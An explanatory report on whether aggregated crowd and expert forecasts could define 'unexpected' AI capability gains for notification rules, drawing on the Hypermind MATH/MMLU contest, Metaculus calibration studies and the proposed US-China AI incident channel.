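# Crowd and expert forecasts as a neutral baseline for judging AI progress unexpected

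## How a forecast can define an unexpected gain

An aggregated forecast combines many people's predictions into one, for example by taking the median. Forecasters have long produced such forecasts about elections and economic growth, and over the past decade they have also produced them about artificial intelligence (AI). They estimate how well the best AI systems will do on a given test by a given date, or when a system will first complete some task.

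These forecasts might also be useful in AI governance. One idea is a duty to notify, which would require a company or government to warn others when an AI system proved more capable than expected. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, counts the sudden emergence of unexpected capabilities among the trickier problems that advanced AI poses for regulators. Such a duty needs an expectation recorded in advance, because afterwards any party can claim that it saw the gain coming. Outside forecasters could provide that expectation, since the developer and its government each have a stake in whether a warning is issued.

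### Turning many guesses into one standard

Many forecasts about AI concern a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the percentage solved. Forecasters predict the state-of-the-art score, which is the best credible score by any system on that benchmark at a given date. A full forecast is a forecast distribution, which covers the range of scores the forecaster thinks possible and assigns a probability to each part of it. The median is the score that the result is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, and the 95th percentile is the score that it has a 5% chance of beating. Once the result is known, its percentile is the probability the forecast gave to lower scores.

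Aggregation combines many such distributions into one, and the choice of method can change which results count as unexpected. Suppose one forecaster is nearly sure of a score between 48 and 52, and another is just as sure of 68 to 72. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 58 to 62, where neither expects the result to land. Averaging their probabilities gives a range of about 48 to 72, with almost no probability between 52 and 68. A result of 70 is therefore far outside the first range but inside the second.

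The parties must also choose a forecast date, when they freeze the forecast that will serve as the standard. If they freeze it three years ahead, almost any result may look surprising. If they let it update until the morning of a release, rumours and hints from the developer will already have moved it, so hardly any result will look surprising.

The next step is resolution, which means deciding what the true answer to the question was, under rules set beforehand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, that some AI models score better when they may use more computing power while answering, and that many models may have trained on the questions later used to test them. The rules therefore have to specify how much computing power a run may use, and which scores are too contaminated by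 such training to count.

The credibility of a stated 5% depends on the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. A single result is not enough to judge calibration. Forecasts can go wrong in two ways that matter for a notification rule. Underprediction means that results repeatedly land in the upper part of the forecast distribution. Overconfidence means that the distributions are too narrow, so results fall outside them too often on either side.

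Organisers can also encourage forecasters to report what they really think with a proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score when they state the probabilities they believe. The best-known example, the Brier score, is a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that some system will pass 60% on a benchmark by December. If she states 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she states 0.9, she expects 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and stating 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and states p expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

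Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters an incentive to state their true beliefs. If the penalty were the plain gap, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so would do better by exaggerating. The incentive can also fail when only the top few scorers win money, because a bold forecast may then have a better chance of winning than an honest one.

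### One result, three triggers

A trigger is a rule for when a government or company must notify others of a capability gain, and its alarm rate is the share of observed gains that it would flag as unexpected. To see how triggers differ, suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40% today. A crowd's combined forecast for the best score a year from now has a median of 60%, a 5th percentile of 50% and a 95th percentile of 72%. A year later, a new system scores 75%.

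| Trigger | Fires above a score of | Result of 63 | Result of 71 | Result of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 60 | fires | fires | fires |
| Gain more than 1.5 times the forecast gain | 70 | silent | fires | fires |
| Score above the 95th percentile | 72 | silent | silent | fires |

All three rules flag the 75, for different reasons. The median trigger fires on about half of all results even when the crowd is perfectly calibrated, so a notice under it is not very informative. If the crowd is calibrated, the 95th-percentile trigger should fire on one result in twenty. If the upper half of the distribution is also shaped like a bell curve, 75 is at roughly the 98th percentile, meaning the crowd gave a result at least that high about a 2% chance. The 1.5-times trigger fires because the system gained 35 points, 1.75 times the 20 the crowd expected. On the same bell-curve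 assumption, its threshold of 70 is near the 91st percentile, so it would fire on about one result in twelve.

Negotiators might like the 1.5-times trigger because it needs only one number from the crowd, but it gives odd results when the starting score changes. If the benchmark had stood at 20 on the forecast date, the crowd's median of 60 would have implied a gain of 40 points and a threshold of 80, so the score of 75 would not have counted as unexpected. If it had stood at 55, the forecast gain would have been 5 points, and a score of 63 would have counted as unexpected despite being comfortably inside the range the crowd thought likely. From a start of 40, the trigger can never be met if the median is 80 or more, because the threshold is then 100% or higher.

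The percentile trigger avoids these problems, but it depends on the width of the forecast distribution. If the median were still 60 but the 95th percentile were 80, the result of 75 would count as expected. The trigger will therefore fire rarely when the crowd's forecast is vague and often when the crowd is overconfident. If the crowd underpredicts, every trigger in the table will fire more often.

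### Where the forecasts come from

Prize contests pay entrants for accurate forecasts on a short list of questions. In one such contest, the 2022 results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks were far above what entrants had expected. Question platforms such as Metaculus keep many questions open to the public and continuously combine the answers. Tournaments recruit a group of forecasters for a limited period, and some include superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments but are not necessarily AI specialists. Researcher surveys send a questionnaire to large numbers of people who publish on AI. Repeated panels question the same experts at intervals, which shows how their views change.

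A treaty or law could not simply refer to "the forecast", because groups of forecasters disagree. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study on whether AI might advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. If a rule required notice of unexpected gains and defined them as those with a forecast probability below 10%, this acceleration would require notice under the superforecasters' forecast but not the experts'.

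There is little track record to show which group of forecasters to prefer. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and not every group of forecasters meets that condition.

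### How predictable capability gains are

A forecast can serve as a standard only if its subject is to some degree predictable. Bengio and colleagues describe the broad performance of AI models as more predictable than their particular abilities. When developers use ten times as much computing power for training, performance across many kinds of task tends to improve by a predictable amount, and this has held while models grew by six orders of magnitude. By contrast, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, instead of gradually as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and they do not yet know whether new methods will make them easier to foresee. According to the same assessment, quoted in Computer Weekly, how models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

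Broad averages are the easiest thing to forecast, but a government mostly wants warning about particular abilities, such as finding security holes in software. A crowd that is honest about its uncertainty should give a wide distribution for a particular ability, so a notification rule with a percentile trigger would raise few alarms.

In the same assessment, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) described four paths for AI to 2030, from a stall near the abilities of 2025 to systems that match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks, and judged all four plausible. If a crowd today gave each path a quarter of the probability, even the arrival of human-level systems by 2030 would not exceed the crowd's 95th percentile. Shorter-term forecasts help because the range of plausible outcomes one year ahead is narrower.

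A surprising score may also mean little outside the test. Bengio and colleagues note that 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software. A trigger based on scores would therefore flag some unimportant gains and miss any dangerous ability that no benchmark measured.

### What governments and published proposals ask for

The closest thing to an official notification arrangement between the leading AI powers is a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. Days before the two presidents approved it at a summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed notification of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The White House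 fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), promises a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. China's State Council used nearly the same words but with "AI" instead of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information the countries would share.

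By November, Bessent was describing it as a way to warn promptly of serious incidents, according to a report on his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He added that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That comes closer to covering capabilities, but exchanging testing methods doesn't oblige either side to report its test results.

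An unexpected gain is different from an incident. A system can score 75 when the crowd expected 60 without harming anyone, and a hospital can lose power because of a system whose abilities everyone knew. The specialists VOA interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel* were discussing incidents. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government first needs domestic rules requiring its companies to report incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

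Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article of October 2026, that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments by AI companies, does not require them to notify regulators either.

Published proposals go further into capabilities, and they mostly rely on thresholds fixed in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which imagines a single government-led effort to build highly capable AI, would require a report whenever a model shows a capability on a pre-specified list. The reporting threshold would sit well below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, to leave time to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants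 to halt the race to superintelligence, bases its thresholds on the size of training runs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). MIRI concedes that better algorithms and hardware will lower these thresholds over time. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) borrows from aviation and nuclear power, where operators must report within hours or at once, but it again calls for reports of incidents.

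Fixed thresholds have weaknesses that make forecasts look attractive. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm that one has been crossed. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to track AI progress at home and in rival countries, but doubts that benchmark results translate well enough into risk to support clear red lines. With a forecast, negotiators would not have to agree on which score is dangerous, because the forecast identifies only which score is surprising. They would still have to deal with the problem of measurement, since an outside forecast of a benchmark inherits all of the benchmark's faults.

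As of November 2026, no known official text or published proposal names an outside forecast as the standard for notifying others of a capability gain. Sarma and colleagues come closest, recommending that governments set explicit triggers, tied to observable indicators, for reassessing their plans. Their examples include an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Events like these would force planners who had assumed slower progress to revise that assumption. Like a forecast-based duty to notify, these triggers compare progress with a stated expectation, but the expectation is the planners' own, and the triggers don't require them to warn anyone. Sarma and colleagues also advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around, which is a reason for caution about writing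 a crowd's median forecast into a treaty.

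## Contests on benchmark scores: MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on machine learning, commissioned a forecasting contest that came close to what a notification rule would need. Outside forecasters gave probability distributions for the best AI systems' scores on set tests at set dates. On the first date, ten months later, two of the four results fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90% chance. Anyone who wants to use such a crowd as a standard has to ask whether the forecasters were poor or the progress was hard to foresee.

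### Four benchmarks, four dates

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Participants predicted the state-of-the-art score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool across the four years, with more of the money going to the later dates. Two further questions, about which countries and organisations would use the most computing power, brought the total prizes to $30,000. Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind directly. Entries closed at the end of September 2021, and 60 to 70 people took part.

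Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems that the system must answer in writing rather than by choosing from a list. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school level to professional qualifications. The third benchmark, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth measures robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Robust accuracy is how often a system still labels an image correctly after an adversary has altered it slightly to cause a mistake.

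MATH looked especially hard. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of its problems. The researchers who built it had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as scale. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

The Hypermind crowd, which later became an example of underprediction, initially predicted faster progress than Steinhardt, the expert who had hired it. Its central forecasts for MATH were 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt wrote at the time that he was not sure the top of his own range would have reached 50%, but he assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong.

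### June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Place in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | far above the 90% range |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | above the 90% range |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | towards the upper end, inside the range |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | towards the lower end, inside the range |

On MATH, forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points, and the actual gain was about 43. On MMLU, if the starting score was 49.8%, as one participant recorded it, they expected a gain of about 7 points, and the actual gain was nearly 18. A trigger set at the forecast's 95th percentile would have fired for both benchmarks, as would one set at 1.5 times the forecast gain. Video recognition would have set off a trigger at the median but not one at the 95th percentile. Robustness fell short of the forecast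 while capabilities exceeded it, which worried Steinhardt because he regards robustness as a safety property.

The MATH record came from Minerva, a language model that Google published on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the question would have resolved below the crowd's forecast of 12.7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. A notification rule that compares scores with forecasts once a year could therefore report little progress just before a very large jump. Checking each new record against the forecast when it appears would avoid this dependence on timing.

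In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, written a few weeks later, Steinhardt explained why Minerva did so well. Google started from PaLM, its existing large general language model, and trained it further on mathematical and technical text amounting to about 5% of the original training data. Google kept the mathematical notation in this text, which earlier data collection had often filtered out. The researchers prompted the model to write its reasoning step by step, then had it generate many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Taking the most common answer added almost 17 points by itself, because correct solutions usually reach the same answer while wrong ones can reach many different answers. Model size mattered less, as the largest version, with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat the version with 62 billion by 7 points. The smaller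 version would still have scored more than three times the crowd's forecast.

Forecasters in 2021 had little evidence that pointed this way. The few published MATH results came from older models, tested without prompting them to reason step by step or taking the most common of several answers. Those results were weak evidence of what a model could do with better technique, so forecasters had good reason to make their forecasts very wide.

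### Poor forecasters or surprising progress

In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, an invited talk at a workshop on AI and mathematics, Steinhardt (2022) discussed what people should and should not conclude from the forecasting miss. He had already considered three ways the contest itself might be at fault.

The pay was so low that few professionals would do much research for it. A $5,000 pool divided among the participants comes to about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. The 2022 prizes totaled only $3,000 for all six questions, or about $8 per person per question.

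Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, and the limit varied by question. Eli Lifland, who took part in the forecasting, complained in 2021, well before any results were known, that the limits made his own forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. He asked readers to look mostly at his medians. Limits like these can make a crowd look more confident than it is.

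The third possibility was that the forecasters lacked the right skills. Hypermind's forecasters were more used to geopolitical questions, and Steinhardt later said that they did not seem especially good at AI questions, or were not trying hard enough.

Two other forecasts help to test these explanations, and the first is Lifland's own. He had one of the best general forecasting records, ranking first overall on the forecasting platform INFER and ninth on Metaculus, according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective*. Yet he expected slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of progress, and the 50.3% on MATH was even further out in his distribution than in the crowd's. He later said that he had not used the full width Hypermind allowed on that question, and that with a better interface he would have put more weight on high scores. But he was about 90% sure that 50.3%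 would still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the result inside his 90% range.

The other is a forecast that Steinhardt bought separately, for about $2,500, from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI. He paid a high hourly rate, and the group used a tool that allowed a distribution of any shape, so neither the pay nor the interface can explain its errors. Samotsvety forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the 50.3% that Google's Minerva reached four years earlier was at about the 75th percentile, which means the group gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher. A forecast for 2022 from the same people would presumably have put 50.3% much further into the tail. Together the two checks cover all three excuses, but they are not independent, since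 Lifland was a member of Samotsvety.

The evidence suggests that hardly anyone foresaw the progress on MATH. The MMLU result is harder to interpret because the cap on forecast width may explain part of the error.

Steinhardt also argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the crowd. He had no recorded forecasts to support this. He reasoned that he had expected slower progress than the crowd but believed he expected faster progress than most colleagues, and he recalled people saying discouraging things about the dataset. A year later he partly retracted the claim. Experts who entered formal forecasts with a little money at stake had done reasonably well, and he suspected that the scepticism he remembered came from casual conversations. This matters for a notification standard because experts' informal remarks may be a poor guide to the forecasts they would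 record under a scoring rule.

Another way to defend the forecasters is to accept that the scores were surprising but question what they measure. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* suggested that the 2021 forecasters had probably expected less investment in AI, and that a fair comparison would look at improvement per dollar. This might vindicate the forecasters' understanding of the technology, but it would not help a government, which needs to know what systems can do regardless of how much was spent on them.

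Lifland's own explanation is more damaging to the forecasters. He thinks he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had drawn attention to the field, and gave too little weight to how quickly scores tend to rise on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, systems passed human performance in about a year and a half. On Lambada, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, which is very close to what happened on MATH. Forecasters could have looked up these precedents in 2021, and might then have given a score of 50% a modest probability instead of almost none.

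### June 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt decided to register his own forecasts for the following June. He worked on them with his research group in one meeting in July 2022, and his written reasoning shows how an informed forecaster can turn messy evidence into a probability distribution.

For MATH, he began with the trend in the record score, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month and at that rate would reach 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big jump, so he assumed 60% of the old speed and got 71%. He then listed improvements that a laboratory could make to Minerva, such as a better method than majority vote for choosing among its answers. He thought a large organisation would probably gain about 21 points if it tried, which again gave 71%.

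He also allowed for the possibility that nobody would try. Six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year. If such releases arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. He estimated that large projects aimed at mathematics appear about 1.1 times a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Years without one kind of release probably tend to lack the other too, and a new model might not use Minerva's methods, so he put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. His median forecast for the score was 71%. The Metaculus crowd's was 74%, and he raised his to 73%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%.

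The MMLU forecast started from a calculation that any participant could have made. DeepMind's Chinchilla model held the record, at 67.5%. On the 19 science and mathematics subjects, out of 57 in total, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A system that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would gain 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, and score 74.2%. After adding other likely improvements and the general trend, the forecaster arrived at a median of 82%.

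| Forecast for 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Metaculus median, last before the result | 76.3% | 86.6% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4 set the new MATH record, and GPT-4 itself set the MMLU record. Steinhardt's forecast was a little high for MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile, and somewhat low for MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better, since its crowd was a bit more optimistic about both and his MMLU forecast was further off. Hypermind did well on MATH, with a narrower distribution than Steinhardt's that still contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's range.

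The second MMLU miss is much harder to excuse than the first MATH miss. Hypermind's forecasts closed in mid-August 2022, about a month after Steinhardt published his reasoning and said that Hypermind's median looked too low. A median of 72.5% was below what two existing systems could already score combined. One participant suspected that people were leaving old forecasts in place, or that the site's chart of current scores led uninformed forecasters to guess lower. Neither guess has been tested, but both concern how the platform was run, not how fast AI was progressing.

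GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was an ordinary result by the forecasts of Steinhardt and Metaculus but an extreme surprise by Hypermind's, though all these forecasts were made within about a month of each other. A treaty would therefore have required a notice about GPT-4 if it named Hypermind as its baseline, but not if it named Metaculus.

The date of the forecast also mattered. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the middle half of the last crowd forecast ran from 85.6% to 87.9%, which closely bracketed the result. OpenAI had announced GPT-4's score in March 2023, so by the end the crowd was probably reporting a known number more than predicting one. On MATH, the crowd's final forecast was further from the result than its July 2022 forecast. The middle half of the final forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH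 dataset* ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, just above the result of 69.6%.

Resolution rules affected the MATH figure too. Any result that a laboratory had reported in a paper or through an official channel counted, whether or not the public could use the model, but systems trained on the test questions were barred. In the paper that set the 69.6% record, OpenAI's researchers also reported a better method for choosing among many answers. It improved performance by about 10 points but did not count, because they had trained it on data that the rules excluded. With that method the score would have been near 80%, well above Steinhardt's median instead of below it. Soon afterwards another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One of the dataset's creators argued that this should not count either, because the problems come from contests that forbid calculators. Others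 replied that the text of the forecasting question did not rule it out.

The questions in Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* copied the Hypermind rules, with a public leaderboard to settle doubtful MMLU cases. Steinhardt himself settled doubtful MATH cases. He admitted that it was a bit sketchy to both make a forecast and resolve it, though he expected most cases to be clear. The rules count a capability as existing only once somebody publishes it. One participant had known GPT-4's MMLU score for many months before it was published and had withdrawn from the question for that reason.

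After these results, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from a separate 2022 tournament, with Hypermind last. The ranking is limited because he was one of the people ranked, the 2022 tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023, and the comparison among the others rests on two results. He acknowledged the small number of results but argued that his reasoning had held up as well as his totals. Most of the sources of improvement he had listed for MATH did contribute, but he had forgotten that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger, and that a new system might be worse than the old one in some respects.

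### June 2024 and June 2025

No outcome has been published for Hypermind's two remaining dates. The Metaculus record is also incomplete. Metaculus closed its MATH question in June 2025 and scheduled the resolution for that August. After the close, the question's page listed it as awaiting resolution, and the entry for June 2024 was blank. The crowd's last median forecast for June 2025 was 97.2%.

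The nearest official figure comes from the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which asked for the best score by 1 January 2025. It resolved at 94.8%, against a final crowd median of 95.05%. The question was worded differently from Hypermind's, so the Hypermind rules might have given a slightly different figure. But wording can't explain the gap between 94.8% and the 52% that the Hypermind crowd forecast in 2021 for June 2025. The record had passed 52% by June 2023, two years early.

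Even the better forecasters underestimated progress over the longer period. In July 2022, after Minerva's result was known, the Metaculus median for June 2025 was 88%, but the best score was about 7 points higher by the start of 2025. Steinhardt's forecast for June 2024 had a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%, a range wide enough that the actual score was unlikely to exceed it.

Missing resolutions would be a serious defect in a notification system, because an unresolved forecast cannot trigger an alert or add to a crowd's calibration record. Benchmarks like MATH make them more likely, since researchers lose interest in the exact record once systems solve nearly everything. Some had moved to reporting scores on a subset of 500 problems, where results had reached 97.3%, but those scores do not resolve a question about the full set.

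### What four questions can show

If the four questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have about a 31% chance of seeing three or more results land above its medians, so the direction of the 2022 errors is very weak evidence of miscalibration. The size of the errors is stronger evidence, because the chance of two or more results landing above the 95th percentile would be about 1.4%.

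But the MATH and MMLU results were not independent, because both benchmarks measure language models and the same wave of research raised both scores. If the two scores always rose together, the chance of a double breach would be 5%, the same as for a single one. That would cast some doubt on the crowd's forecasts, but it could be bad luck. The 2023 miss on MMLU is some further evidence against Hypermind, though it comes from the same platform and benchmark.

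The choice of benchmarks also biases the result. Steinhardt's group had helped build MATH and MMLU as hard tests on which existing systems did badly, and scores on new tests of that kind have often risen suddenly early on. Forecasters may do better on older benchmarks, or on questions about AI in general. In a reply to a reader of his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland warned against updating too strongly on these few data points. He cited an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions that had found weak evidence of the opposite error, that the crowd expected more progress than occurred. But he thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant to the future of AI than the average Metaculus question.

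Four questions are enough to reveal a very large forecasting failure, such as the one on MATH in 2022, but too few to measure the kind of moderate bias that would matter most for setting a trigger. If results exceeded a crowd's 95th percentile 15% of the time instead of 5%, a notification rule based on that percentile would produce three times as many alarms as intended. Over four independent questions, the average number of breaches would be 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the most likely number in either case is zero.

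## The record of Metaculus across all AI questions

Measuring a moderate bias takes many more than four questions. Metaculus had listed 259 questions about AI by mid-2021, and researchers published four studies of the resolved ones between 2021 and 2023. Besides benchmarks, the questions cover the price of computing power, the market value of technology companies, the number of new papers on a topic, and whether a development will happen by a given date. The studies can therefore show whether forecasters make the same mistake about every aspect of AI.

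### The first count, in 2021

The earliest study, from July 2021, covered the 64 questions that had resolved by then. It used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, because later forecasts are often made after the answer has become obvious.

Of the 64 questions, 41 asked whether a development would occur by a set date. The crowd's median probabilities implied that about 17.5 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. But AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together, so the true chance was higher. The most sceptical quarter of forecasters expected 13.7 at most, and 11 is not surprising compared with that.

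Another 16 questions had numerical answers. Eight results implied faster progress than forecast and eight implied slower, so there was no sign of bias in either direction. However, only two results fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, compared with about eight expected from a calibrated crowd. If the questions are independent, the chance of two or fewer is about 0.2%, which is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence. The two results in the middle half were both counts of published papers, which forecasters can predict quite well by extending the trend.

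The remaining seven results came from a set of 41 questions asking when something would happen. Six of the seven events came earlier than the crowd expected, but these questions resolve only when the event occurs, so the results leave out events that are running late. The crowd's forecasts for all 41 questions implied that at least six should have resolved by mid-2021, so seven resolutions are not evidence of unexpectedly fast progress. A notification system that judged its forecasters only on resolved "when" questions would make almost any crowd look too slow.

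Prieto (2023), whose own study comes later, describes this evidence of a bias towards faster progress as weak and inconclusive.

The bias may also have more to do with yes-or-no questions than with AI. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that prices on Manifold, a site where users bet on outcomes, overstate the chance of "yes" across all topics by around 8 percentage points early in a question's life and by about 1 point near the end. A trigger based on yes-or-no forecasts would then fire too rarely, because the crowd would have given events too high a probability.

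### Better than guessing

Two studies in 2023 measured how accurate the forecasts were, regardless of direction. In March, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* compared Brier scores. A lower Brier score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The crowd scored 0.126 on all questions and 0.237 on AI questions, and the analysis described the AI score as close to random.

Metaculus replied with a review of 152 resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 asking for a number. It objected that the Brier score of 0.237 came from a small subset, and calculated 0.207 for the full set. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a poor Brier score on questions that are close to a coin toss. Someone who correctly gives every event a 29% chance can expect a score of 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.206. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd did worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of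 the time.

For numerical questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which treats one forecast as many yes-or-no forecasts ("will the result be below 10?", "below 11?" and so on) and averages their Brier scores. The review scored two aggregates. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes, because averaging tends to make forecasts too cautious.

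| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Both aggregates clearly beat guessing, although Metaculus evaluated its own forecasts. The more sophisticated aggregate did slightly worse on numerical questions. In the discussion that followed, the researcher who ran the calculations explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions it got most wrong, and that pushing its forecasts further towards the extremes made this worse. A notification rule based on the 95th percentile would be affected by the same overconfidence.

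The gap between the aggregates was larger for early forecasts. On the 13 yes-or-no AI questions with a forecast a year before resolution, the Community Prediction scored 0.254, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107. This sample is too small to establish which aggregate is better.

### Testing for bias

Researchers can check whether results tend to come in above or below the forecasts, which an accuracy score does not show, by finding where each result fell as a percentile of its forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and have the right width, a tenth of results should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on, so the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near 1 if the forecasts are too low, and near both 0 and 1 if the forecasts are overconfident.

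The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether results are spread evenly across the percentiles. It finds the largest gap between the share of results below each percentile and the share expected from an even spread. With 69 results, that gap has to exceed about 0.16 before researchers can reject an even spread at the usual 5% level.

Javier Prieto applied this test to a tournament that Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Hypermind contest, had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists a $50,000 prize pool. To qualify for prizes, entrants had to answer every question, including long-range ones that did not affect their scores, so they had little financial reason to think hard about those. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. For each of these, Prieto took the Metaculus Prediction at the moment the question closed and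 found the percentile at which the result fell (*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, 2023). He reversed the scale where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a higher percentile always meant faster progress.

Over all 69 questions together, Prieto could not reject an even spread, but the test is not very sensitive at the extremes. As many as 14 of the 69 results could lie above the 95th percentile without the test rejecting an even spread, provided the others were evenly distributed. A calibrated crowd would produce only three or four, so a trigger at that percentile would then fire four times as often as intended.

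Opposite errors can also cancel out. If half the questions always landed in the upper half of their forecasts and the rest always in the lower half, the combined percentiles could look perfectly even. Prieto found something like this in the tournament when he separated the questions by subject.

| Subject of the forecast | Actual results compared with forecasts | Likely effect on a trigger |
|---|---|---|
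| Benchmark scores | higher | fires too often |
| Computing hardware, such as chip performance per dollar | lower | fires too rarely |
| Number of research papers | lower | fires too rarely |
| Economic indicators, such as company values | slightly lower, within chance | little effect |

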